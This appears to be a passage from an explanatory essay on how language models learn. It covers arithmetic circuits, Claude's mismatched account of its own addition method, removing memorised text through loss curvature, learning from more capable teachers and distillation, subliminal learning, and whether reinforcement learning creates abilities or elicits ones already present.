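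They checked that the models use this representation by running them on a different sum and inserting the line and dial positions for the original number. This pushed the models back towards the original answer by 7.21 on their measure, compared with 8.34 for the real activations. They propose that the models add by rotation, much as Nanda's network does, but they could not isolate the step that combines the dials of the two numbers into the dials of the sum.

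The two accounts disagree about that step. Much of the evidence fits both, because a neuron that is active when a sum ends in 5 follows a narrow rule but also responds to a position on the ten-mark dial. The models might combine the dials with the trigonometric identities, which would be a general procedure, or with many separate rules such as "7 and 8 give 5". *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic an open problem.

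### How Claude adds and how it explains its answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. Single neurons in such a model often do several unrelated jobs, so the researchers used the method described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues). They trained a replacement for the model's MLPs, made of 30 million "features" that are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced which features affected which others.

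They found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One uses rough sizes, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a sum that ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is the correct answer, 95. Like column addition, the second path relies on remembered sums of single digits.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The features active while it produced the answer didn't match this description. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to give explanations by simulating those in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process. On their account, Claude copied the explanation from people but not the method. Its training text may well have mentioned estimating a sum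 and checking the last digit, however, so it is less clear that Claude found its method itself than that Nanda's network did. A model's description of its own method is poor evidence of what the method is. The result is for a single-word answer, though, and a model that writes out each step may well follow the schoolbook method.

The last-digit path also works outside arithmetic problems. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active just before the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence of a reusable procedure, because a stored answer to "36 + 59" would not help with a citation.

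### Taking memorised text out of the weights

Researchers might also be able to separate stored material from general procedures across a whole model. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tried this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), using a 7-billion-weight model from the generation before Olmo 3. Their method uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Influence functions also use curvature, but to trace single documents.

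If a direction in the weights stores one memorised passage, changing the weights along it will badly damage the model's prediction of that passage and hardly affect anything else. Suppose the curvature of the loss along this direction is 100 for that passage and 0 for 999 other texts, which gives an average of 0.1. A direction that all 1,000 texts use, with a curvature of 2 for each, has an average of 2. Directions that store memorised passages therefore look flatter, when averaged over many texts, than directions that many texts share.

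For each matrix of weights W, Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature from two smaller matrices. A records how the inputs to W vary together, and G does the same for the gradients of the loss at its output. Let uᵢ and vⱼ be the main directions of G and A, with strengths λᵢ and μⱼ. The curvature of the component of W that links vⱼ to uᵢ is about λᵢμⱼ. The researchers kept the components with the highest curvature until they had 60 per cent of the total, and set the rest to zero:

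W′ = Σ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) · uᵢvⱼᵀ, summed over the pairs (i, j) that they kept

They did this to two of the MLP matrices in each of three layers, then compared the edited model with the original on several kinds of task.

| Task | Percentage of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99 |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86 |
| Mathematics | 66–74 |
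| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16 |

The edit removed most of the recitation and left logical reasoning almost unchanged. It also did some general harm, raising perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8. It impaired recall of rare facts more than recall of common ones. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes research that agrees with these results, in which factual questions depended most on memorisation and reasoning depended on it less.

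In mathematics, the edited model could still reason through a problem but failed at the addition. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original model and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

This doesn't show that the original model had memorised its sums. Merullo and colleagues point out that the flat directions might hold a precise mechanism that is needed for few texts. A rotation circuit like the one in Nanda's network would probably look flat in a language model, because predicting most text doesn't require it. The method separates weights used for many tasks from weights used for few, and a procedure can be in either group. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026)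 reports a related limit in image generators, where a different measure of curvature could detect a model's shift into memorising but not how often it copied a particular image.

Removal may not be permanent either, since memorised text tends to come back after further training. *Memory Dial* (2026) instead trains models under different amounts of pressure to memorise and compares their behaviour. This makes cause and effect clearer, although even the lowest setting doesn't eliminate memorisation.

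### How an explanation can fit and still be wrong

A circuit may explain only the cases that researchers used to find it. Nikankin and colleagues used problems that the models answered correctly and in which each number and result was a single token. Their score of 0.96 is therefore weak evidence that the circuit explains ten-digit sums, where the model has to carry from one token to the next. Models that split numbers into single digits may need a different method even for short sums.

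Switching off part of a model can also mislead researchers. If several parts do the same job, the model may still be able to do the task without one of them, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the disabled part played no role. Disabling a part can also lower accuracy just by disrupting the rest of the network, so experiments need controls in which researchers disable the same number of other neurons.

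Researchers also choose the categories. Nikankin and colleagues matched neurons to types of rule they had devised themselves, and 9 per cent of the important neurons fitted none. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even those explain only a small part of what the model does.

An explanation of one network also doesn't necessarily apply to another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes experiments in which changing the training settings produced a different circuit for the same modular sums. Nanda's network shows that a transformer can find a general procedure from answers alone, but because it had only one layer and one task, it doesn't show that a large language model usually does.

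The best way to test an explanation is to use it to predict errors on new cases. If Claude adds using two paths, one for the sum's rough size and one for its exact last digit, its wrong answers should often have the right last digit but be 10 too high or too low. Forgetting to carry would also make an answer 10 too low, but only in sums that require carrying. If Claude sometimes answered 95 to 31 + 54, which is 85 and requires no carrying, that would be evidence for the two paths.

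## What a learner takes from a more capable teacher

Nanda's network trained only on sums and had to develop its own way of adding. A language model gets much more help. People who could already do the tasks it learns wrote most of its pretraining text, and stronger models often write its fine-tuning data. One might expect a model that copies such teachers to do no better than they do.

### Predicting a text and writing it

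Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that pretraining does not limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote its training text, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its prime factors, as in "8633, 89, 97". Whoever made the list could pick two primes and multiply them. A model that has read "8633" must factor it to predict "89" with confidence.

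*Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a web page that accompanies a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a medical example. A doctor's report describes a patient with confusion and tremors, then gives the level of ammonia in the blood. The doctor only had to write down a measurement, but the model has to predict it from the symptoms. The model gives "elevated" a probability of 70 per cent and "normal" 20 per cent. The next word is "normal", so the loss is −log 0.2, or about 1.6. Over many reports, training reduces such losses by making the model better at inferring measurements from symptoms. Nothing in the procedure stops this improvement at the level of a doctor.

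Some readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that its title is about what GPTs are, while its argument is about the task they are trained on. A network trained on prediction might end up doing many other things internally. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar point by comparing AI with people, who on one level predict what they will sense next.

Yudkowsky had also called the training task, predicting text, harder than "being an actual human". Critics replied that a task's difficulty depends on how well it must be done, since anyone can predict text badly. In the discussion, he endorsed a more modest reading, that training a system on this task does not guarantee it will end up only as competent as a human.

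The modest version of the argument seems right, but it doesn't show how far above human level a model will get. Yudkowsky didn't expect GPTs to factor large numbers. A network that can't learn to factor can still reduce its loss a little by learning that lists of numbers and their factors contain numbers, and it may never learn anything better.

A model can also have abilities that its output doesn't show. Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress who knows a person well enough to guess their mistakes. When she plays that person, she makes the same mistakes, although she may know better. A model that predicts human errors accurately will likewise reproduce them under ordinary sampling.

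### Proteins and other data without a demonstrator

tailcalled argued that GPT models get their abilities mostly by imitating people. Critics pointed to transformers trained only on protein sequences, which are strings of letters standing for amino acids. These models come to represent aspects of how proteins fold and what they do, although no one has demonstrated either to them. tailcalled replied that the ability came from evolution, and that a model trained on random strings of amino acids would learn no biology.

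That is true of random strings, but natural proteins are like the weather records in the earlier example, which contain information but no demonstration. Evolution produced these proteins, but a list of them doesn't show how evolution works or which mutations failed. A model of proteins therefore learns what working proteins have in common without copying anyone's behaviour. If this counted as imitation, so would learning from almost anything.

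A network trained on human text can learn things the writers didn't understand, if the text contains enough information about those things. For example, people write tide tables, but the pattern in the numbers comes mainly from the Moon and the Sun. A network could learn to predict tides from a million old tables even if the clerks who copied them knew nothing about astronomy.

### Copying a learner at every stage

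Byrnes accepts that a model can copy what a capable system knows at a particular moment, but he doubts that it can copy the process by which the system learned it. His main example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself.

He proposed a thought experiment in which AlphaZero trains at chess until it reaches a rating of 2500, about the level of a grandmaster. Researchers save versions of it along the way and train a transformer on this whole record of improvement. They then fix the transformer's weights and see whether it can continue the series up to 3500. Under the usual rating formula, a player with a lead of 1,000 points expects to score

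1 / (1 + 10^(−1000/400)) ≈ 0.997

points per game, so this would be an enormous improvement. Byrnes is confident that the transformer would fail. AlphaZero improved by searching through possible moves and adjusting its weights over millions of games, and he thinks that a network can't pick up this process from examples of its results. He expects the same problem with a person who spends months mastering a new subject.

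The researcher debating Byrnes thought that a future imitator could succeed if it had a simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero. Another participant described how a language model could write out a search as text, correct its estimates of each position and then train on the corrections. Byrnes didn't dispute that this might work, but argued that something other than imitating a teacher would then be changing the model's weights.

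The comparison with AlphaZero may make human learning look harder to copy than it is. Saved versions of AlphaZero contain only the results of learning, whereas people leave drafts, notebooks and arguments in which one person corrects another. A model trained on these could learn something about how people improve. But a model that gets better after imitating a teacher isn't a counterexample to Byrnes's claim if further training caused the improvement. Olmo 3, for instance, went beyond what it had learned from other models' reasoning only after more training, much of it with rewards.

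### Weak players with a stronger pupil

Chess also provides a direct test of whether a model can beat every player it copied. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained transformers with 50 million weights on games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The models learned to predict the text of each game without being shown the board or told the rules. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

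The results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a program favours the model's likeliest outputs. If the model gives option i the probability pᵢ, the usual rule at temperature τ is

pᵢ(τ) = pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

At τ = 1, the probabilities stay the same. If a model gives three moves probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, τ = 0.5 changes them to about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. When τ is close to zero, the program almost always plays the most likely move.

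At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this kind of improvement can't happen at a temperature of 1 under some simple assumptions. Suppose all the players face the same positions and contribute equally to the data. A perfect copy then chooses each move as if it had picked one of the k players at random, so its average score per move is

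R(copy) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k

An average can't be higher than its highest member, so exact imitation does have a ceiling here.

Lowering the temperature turns the copy into something more like a vote. Suppose there are two plausible moves in each position, and each player finds the better one 70 per cent of the time. If three players make their mistakes independently, the chance that most of them are right is

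0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

With 11 players, it is about 0.92, so a model that always plays the most common move can do much better than any single player.

A majority vote doesn't help if the players share a misconception. Suppose they all go wrong in the same 30 per cent of positions and are right in the rest. The majority then finds the better move 70 per cent of the time, just as each player does, however many players vote. If they share only some of their mistakes, voting can remove the others. But if everyone goes wrong in the same 20 per cent of positions, no number of voters can get more than 80 per cent right.

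Zhang and colleagues think their third model did not surpass the players it learned from because its data lacked variety. In positions common enough to compare, the moves in that data varied less than those in the other two sets. The lower temperature helped most in a small number of positions, as one would expect if it removed occasional blunders. They caution that correcting errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

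Voting can work even when most of the voters are wrong, as long as their wrong answers differ. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created 100 simulated experts who each knew only 20 per cent of a set of invented facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on their statements got more than 80 per cent of the facts right when it always gave its likeliest answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

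A model can also do better than its teachers if they mostly write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly but only 10 per cent of questions about cryptography, while a cryptographer does the reverse. If the lawyer wrote 90 per cent of the legal text, an exact copy gets

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

of legal questions right. If the cryptographer wrote 90 per cent of the text on cryptography, the copy also gets 82 per cent right there. Each expert averages 50 per cent over the two subjects, so the copy beats both even at a temperature of 1. It can do so because the experts no longer contribute equally on every question, as Zhang and colleagues' proof requires.

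Abreu and colleagues add a case in which no single teacher knows the answer. One expert might know that Mira is the capital of an invented country, and another that Mira's mayor is called Osk. A model that has learned both facts could name the mayor of the country's capital, though neither expert could. A model is more likely to learn to combine facts in this way if doing so is simpler than memorising each answer separately. This goes further than correcting errors, but the answer still follows from the teachers' combined knowledge.

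### What the imitators of ChatGPT learned

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, many developers tried to reproduce its abilities cheaply by fine-tuning smaller models on its answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues examined what these models gained. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the best imitator's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

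Tests with known answers gave different results. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The broad data covered many kinds of conversations, while the targeted data was about 6,000 short factual questions with answers from ChatGPT.

| Model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After targeted imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 |
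| 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Broad imitation training lowered both models' scores but made them sound much more like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model without imitation training also gave a list 13 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent after imitation training on 150 million tokens. A second answer from ChatGPT itself was also a list 83 per cent of the time. The imitation models had learned to write confident, tidy answers, and non-expert raters often missed the mistakes.

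Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a model gets most of its abilities from pretraining and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to use them. Their experiments with targeted data show that imitation can also improve performance on a particular kind of task. Their broad data contained relatively little about any one kind of fact, so the result with that data may reflect the breadth of what they were trying to copy more than the effects of imitation in general.

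### Copying reasoning compared with practising it

Later experiments found that students could gain much more from a teacher's written reasoning. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. They trained one with more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, code and science, with no teacher. They fine-tuned the other on about 800,000 examples from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, without RL. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on a single attempt.

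| Test | RL alone | Distillation | The teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500, mathematics | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, advanced science | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

On all four tests, the distilled model scored higher than the model that practised and lower than its teacher. The two methods did not have the same resources, since the distilled model benefited from everything its teacher had learned, including through the teacher's own RL.

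The contrast with the imitators of ChatGPT probably has several causes. Qwen2.5-32B was a stronger starting point than the 2023 models, and DeepSeek's examples contained long chains of reasoning. The difference Ruis and colleagues found between facts and methods may also matter, since a method carries over to new problems more easily than a fact does.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, compared a small mathematical model with a copy trained further by RL. The original solved 62.6 per cent of test problems and the copy 74.8 per cent. Fine-tuning the original on its own correct answers raised its score only to 63.4 per cent, while fine-tuning it on the RL-trained copy's answers raised it to 74.2 per cent. On this test, the original gained almost all of the copy's improvement by imitation.

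They also tested whether distillation lets a student solve problems it previously could not. They sampled 256 answers to each problem and checked whether any was correct. They trained one student only on problems it could already solve in some of its attempts. It became more accurate, but the range of problems it could solve did not grow, and it did worse on the hardest ones. A publicly available student of DeepSeek-R1, trained on about 800,000 of its teacher's responses, did solve a wider range.

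Kim and colleagues infer that learning a teacher's style of reasoning makes a student more reliable, while learning new knowledge extends what it can do. Their evidence is suggestive, but the two students differed in how much they trained as well as in what they could have learned. Training students on the same number of examples, with and without new knowledge, would separate the effect of the knowledge from the effect of more training.

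These scores don't measure how the students would do on unfamiliar tasks, because the tests consist of mathematics, science and programming problems, and the training data contained many similar ones. A fairer test would take a distilled model and an RL-trained model that score similarly on familiar problems, then give both a task with new rules.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

A student model can also pick up a trait that no one can see in its teacher's output. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure and test it further in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards anything except numbers and punctuation. The researchers fine-tune a second copy of the model on 10,000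 of these lists, without the instruction. When they ask this copy for its favourite animal, it sometimes names cats far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student share starting weights, so an ordinary code in the numbers is an unlikely explanation, because any good reader could learn one. A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose the student has weights θ₀, and the teacher has the same weights plus a small change Δ. For some input, let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g·Δ. One small training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by

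s = η (g·Δ) g

where η is the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply it by the teacher's own change:

s·Δ = η (g·Δ)²

A square is never negative, so the student's step can't point away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. In a network with two weights, let g = (1, 2), Δ = (0.03, 0.01) and η = 1. Then g·Δ = 0.05, and the student moves by (0.05, 0.10). Both weights move in the same direction as the teacher's, even if the input is a list of numbers and the teacher's change concerns cats. If the two models start from different weights, their outputs differ for many other reasons and the calculation no longer applies.

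The calculation covers one small training step and assumes a teacher whose weights have changed. It doesn't guarantee a noticeable effect after long training, and it doesn't cover the cat experiment, where the teacher differed from the student only in its instructions.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile in the open models they tested. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ fixed and adds a simpler matrix to them:

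W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

Here B and A are small matrices that training adjusts, α scales the change, and the rank r limits how complicated the change can be. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, a rank of 8 means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

In one experiment, the teacher's instructions were about wolves. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After LoRA training, it did so in 50.4 per cent at rank 32, but in 1.0 per cent at rank 2 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. It also mostly disappeared when the researchers removed the standard opening instruction, which names the model as Qwen, before asking about animals. For cats and eagles, applying the LoRA change only where the name "Qwen" appeared recovered most of the effect.

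These results show that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to pass on a preference, at least in these models. They don't establish how it works in OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues found it reliably, because OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning procedure. Subliminal learning still matters for tracing where a behaviour came from, because someone searching the student's training data for cats would find only numbers.

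### Signs of an undisclosed teacher

A developer may mistakenly say that a model learned an ability without a teacher. Guo and colleagues report that they pretrained DeepSeek-R1's base model only on web pages and e-books, and did not deliberately add model-generated text. But some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly.

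One way to limit this problem is to use a model released before the suspected teacher. Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After RL, it solved 22.3 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9 per cent for a version with ordinary fine-tuning. It can't have learned this from published outputs of OpenAI's reasoning models, though it could have seen answers from earlier chatbots.

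When no such model is available, a judge can compare outputs. Similar style is weak evidence, because a model can pick up ChatGPT's lists and tone from the web. A model that calls itself ChatGPT may have done the same. Shared mistakes are more informative, especially odd ones. Suppose the suspected teacher gives a strange wrong answer to each of 20 questions, and the model under examination repeats 10 of them. If a student would repeat each mistake with a probability of 0.5 and an unrelated model with a probability of 0.1, and the questions are independent, the result is

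(0.5/0.1)¹⁰ × (0.5/0.9)¹⁰ ≈ 27,000

times as likely for a student. But perhaps both models learned the mistakes from the same web pages. If a model with those pages but no teacher would repeat each mistake with a probability of 0.4, the ratio falls to

(0.5/0.4)¹⁰ × (0.5/0.6)¹⁰ ≈ 1.5

which is hardly evidence at all. The judge therefore needs to test other models with similar training text and see how often they make the same mistakes.

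A model's owner can make copying easier to detect by planting distinctive answers to rare questions and looking for them in other models. But this gives some customers worse answers, and Gudibande and colleagues considered the drawbacks of existing defences against imitation too great for practical use. Planted answers can also spread through the web. Gudibande and colleagues built most of their imitation data from ChatGPT conversations that other people had posted. Finding a planted answer would show that the teacher's output reached the student, but not who collected it or why.

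These limits matter in disputes between laboratories over distillation, such as those of 2026. A company that accuses a rival may have records of accounts that sent its model huge numbers of similar questions. Such records can show that someone collected answers on a large scale. To show that the rival trained a particular model on those answers, the company also needs evidence about the rival's training data or that model's behaviour.

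If developers admitted training a model on a rival's answers, that wouldn't settle which abilities came from the rival. Suppose a model solves 40 per cent of a set of problems before fine-tuning and 70 per cent afterwards, and some of the fine-tuning data came from a rival. The developers then repeat the training without that data. If the new model solves 65 per cent, the rival's answers added 5 points to what the rest of the training could achieve, whereas if it solves 42 per cent, they added 28.

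## Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or selects existing ones

The larger Olmo model got better at AIME problems during RLVR, either because it learned to do something new or because RL made it more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. People who favour the second explanation say that RL elicits abilities instead of creating them.

### Giving the earlier model more attempts

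If RL only makes a model more reliable, the pre-RL model should match its performance when given more attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers sample n answers to each problem, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. They then calculate

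pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and average the results over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the proportion of choices that contain no correct answer. With four answers, one of them correct, there are six possible pairs and three lack the correct answer, so pass@2 is 0.5. Putting the observed success rate of 1/4 into the simpler formula would give 0.44, and this shortcut comes out too low on average.

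Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 2 per cent of its attempts. After RL, it solves 60 of them in 80 per cent of its attempts and never solves the other 40. The table shows the expected percentage of problems solved.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 48 |
| 10 | 18 | 60 |
| 50 | 64 | 60 |
| 256 | 99 | 60 |

Someone who asks each question once is much better off with the RL model, but it solves no new problems and can no longer solve 40 that the base model could. The base model already had the ability to solve the other 60 if one success in 256 attempts counts as ability, but not if ability requires succeeding at least half the time.

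### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in real models (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025). In one experiment, they trained Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 difficult competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The table gives percentages.

| RL steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
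|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The model became far more reliable, but the range of problems it could solve shrank a little. Between steps 150 and 450, its single-attempt score rose by 16 points on its training problems but by only 3 on new ones, so much of the later training seems to have taught it those particular problems.

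The researchers saw similar crossovers in programming and in problems with pictures. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Distillation, unlike RL, widened the range of problems a model could solve.

RL can make a model worse at problems it hasn't solved, because the model uses the same weights for every problem. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that models gave fewer distinct answers as RL went on, even to questions they had not yet answered correctly. A model that has learned to favour one approach on easy problems may stop trying the unusual approach that a hard problem needs.

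Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the base model could already produce all the reasoning of the RL model. Part of their evidence is that the RL model's answers to two AIME problems had low perplexity under the base model. I think this is the weakest part of their case. Perplexity depends on the average loss per token, so a few improbable tokens hardly change it. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has an average loss of 0.3 per token, or a perplexity of 1.35. If the base model instead gave ten of those tokens a probability of 1 per cent, the perplexity would rise only to 1.41. But the base model would be about 5 × 10¹⁸ times less likely to write that answer, and those ten tokens might be the ones that solved the problem.

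### Finding better answers without training

If a base model already has the skill, it may be possible to bring it out without changing any weights. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by favouring answers that are already likely under the base model. Their method, power sampling, is designed to sample each complete answer x with probability proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the base model's probability of x and α is 4.

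Lowering the temperature also favours likely outputs, but one token at a time. Suppose a model can begin a solution in two ways. The first opening leads to a single solution with a probability of 0.4, and the second leads to two solutions with a probability of 0.3 each, or 0.6 together. At a temperature of 1/4, sampling compares 0.4⁴ with 0.6⁴ and picks the second opening 84 per cent of the time. Power sampling compares 0.4⁴ with 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ and picks the first opening 61 per cent of the time, because it leads to the most likely complete solution.

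No one can calculate these probabilities for every possible answer, so the program approximates them. It writes part of an answer, goes back to a random point and rewrites the text from there. It then keeps either the old or the new version, favoring the one to which the base model assigns a higher probability. The program uses no information about which answers are correct. In Karan and Du's experiments, this procedure took about nine times as many tokens as writing the answer once.

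The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the percentage of problems answered correctly, counting one final answer per problem. The RL model had trained on mathematics problems similar to those in the first row.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, mathematics | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| HumanEval, programming | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
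| GPQA, science | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |

In mathematics, RL added 29 points and power sampling added 25. Low temperature alone added 19, so making the model less random accounts for much of RL's apparent benefit on this test. RL was easier to beat on another model, Phi-3.5-mini, because it barely improved mathematics and made programming worse. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler with the same target distribution that is 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons.

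Results were different on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME. On the 2024 problems, power sampling scored 9.6 per cent, ordinary sampling 10.0 and the RL-trained model 23.1. On the 2025 problems, power sampling scored 13.8 per cent, about the same as always taking the most likely token, while the RL-trained model scored 22.9.

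The result shows that RL can do more than make a model's already likely outputs more likely. But it doesn't prove that the base model couldn't produce good answers. With power sampling, the base model got stuck repeating itself about twice as often as before, so the problem may have been how the sampler handles long answers.

### Knowing a step and knowing when to take it

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a base model can already check a result, set a subgoal or abandon a bad approach, and that reinforcement learning teaches it when to do each.

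To test this, they sorted the sentences that a reasoning model writes into 5 to 15 kinds of step, using the model's activations. For each kind, they found a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes the base model more likely to take that kind of step when added to its activations. They then built a hybrid. The base model wrote the text, but wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add. The researchers measured how much of the improvement the hybrid recovered:

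recovery = (hybrid score − base score) / (reasoning model's score − base score)

On MATH-500, a base model with 32 billion weights scored 61.1, the hybrid 81.8 and the RL-trained model 95.8, so the hybrid recovered 20.7 of the 34.7 points gained through RL, or 60 per cent. Over four RL-trained models and three tests, the recovery averaged about 76 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for distilled models. The choice of step mattered, since choosing the kind of step at random cut the recovery to between 20 and 28 per cent in the two models the researchers checked.

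On the two harder tests, the hybrids of the two larger RL-trained models fell below the average, recovering only about half to three-fifths of the improvement. The researchers had also trained the steering vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's next tokens, so the vectors may contain some of what that model learned through RL.

I also doubt that "only timing" is a good description of what remains. A pupil who can carry a digit but doesn't know when to carry can't add. If a teacher says "now" at the right moments, the pupil gets the sums right, but the teacher is supplying part of the ability.

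Zhang and colleagues had the base model generate text, but replaced its most likely token with the RL model's wherever the two differed. These replacements occurred at about 4 per cent of positions. On 120 AIME problems, the base model scored 10.0 per cent, the mixture 18.4 per cent and the RL model 19.3 per cent.

The answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so four per cent meant that the RL model made about 250 choices in each one. Some were easy to imitate. Every mixed answer began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word raised its score to 13.2. The later choices were harder to imitate. When the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" at places where the RL model often did, the score fell to 4.5. The RL model wrote "Wait" when it had a reason to, such as a total that might count something twice, while the fixed rule inserted the word whether or not there was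 a reason.

A larger model shows the same kind of change in how it uses tools. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) used RL to train a model with 120 billion weights to answer questions about charts. Its score on one chart test rose from 39.4 to 50.6 per cent when it had tools for cropping images and running code, but only from 15.9 to 16.1 per cent without them. RL apparently taught the model to measure a chart with code and did little to improve its ability to read one without tools. Mehta and Chen work for Surge AI, which built both the training tasks and this test, but that wouldn't explain why the score hardly changed without the tools.

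### Problems that the starting model never solved

Base models can already solve many of the problems that RL "fixes", but only some of the time. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level word problems that a small model got wrong when it always took the most likely token and got right after RL. With random sampling, the base model solved them 23.5 per cent of the time, and it solved each one at least once within 64 attempts.

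*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a much harder test for the elicitation view. The researchers generated a family of artificial puzzles meant to require unfamiliar strategies. The starting model, which had already had some post-training, solved none of them in 128 attempts at each. After RL in stages, it solved all 100 test puzzles.

The 12,800 failures over 100 puzzles imply an average success rate below roughly 0.02 per cent, whereas zero successes in 128 attempts at one puzzle would be compatible with a rate of about 2 per cent. By any practical threshold, the model lacked the ability at first and later had it. According to *RL Grokking Recipe*, prolonged RL in the ProRL study also extended what a model could do on puzzles where it had started out poorly.

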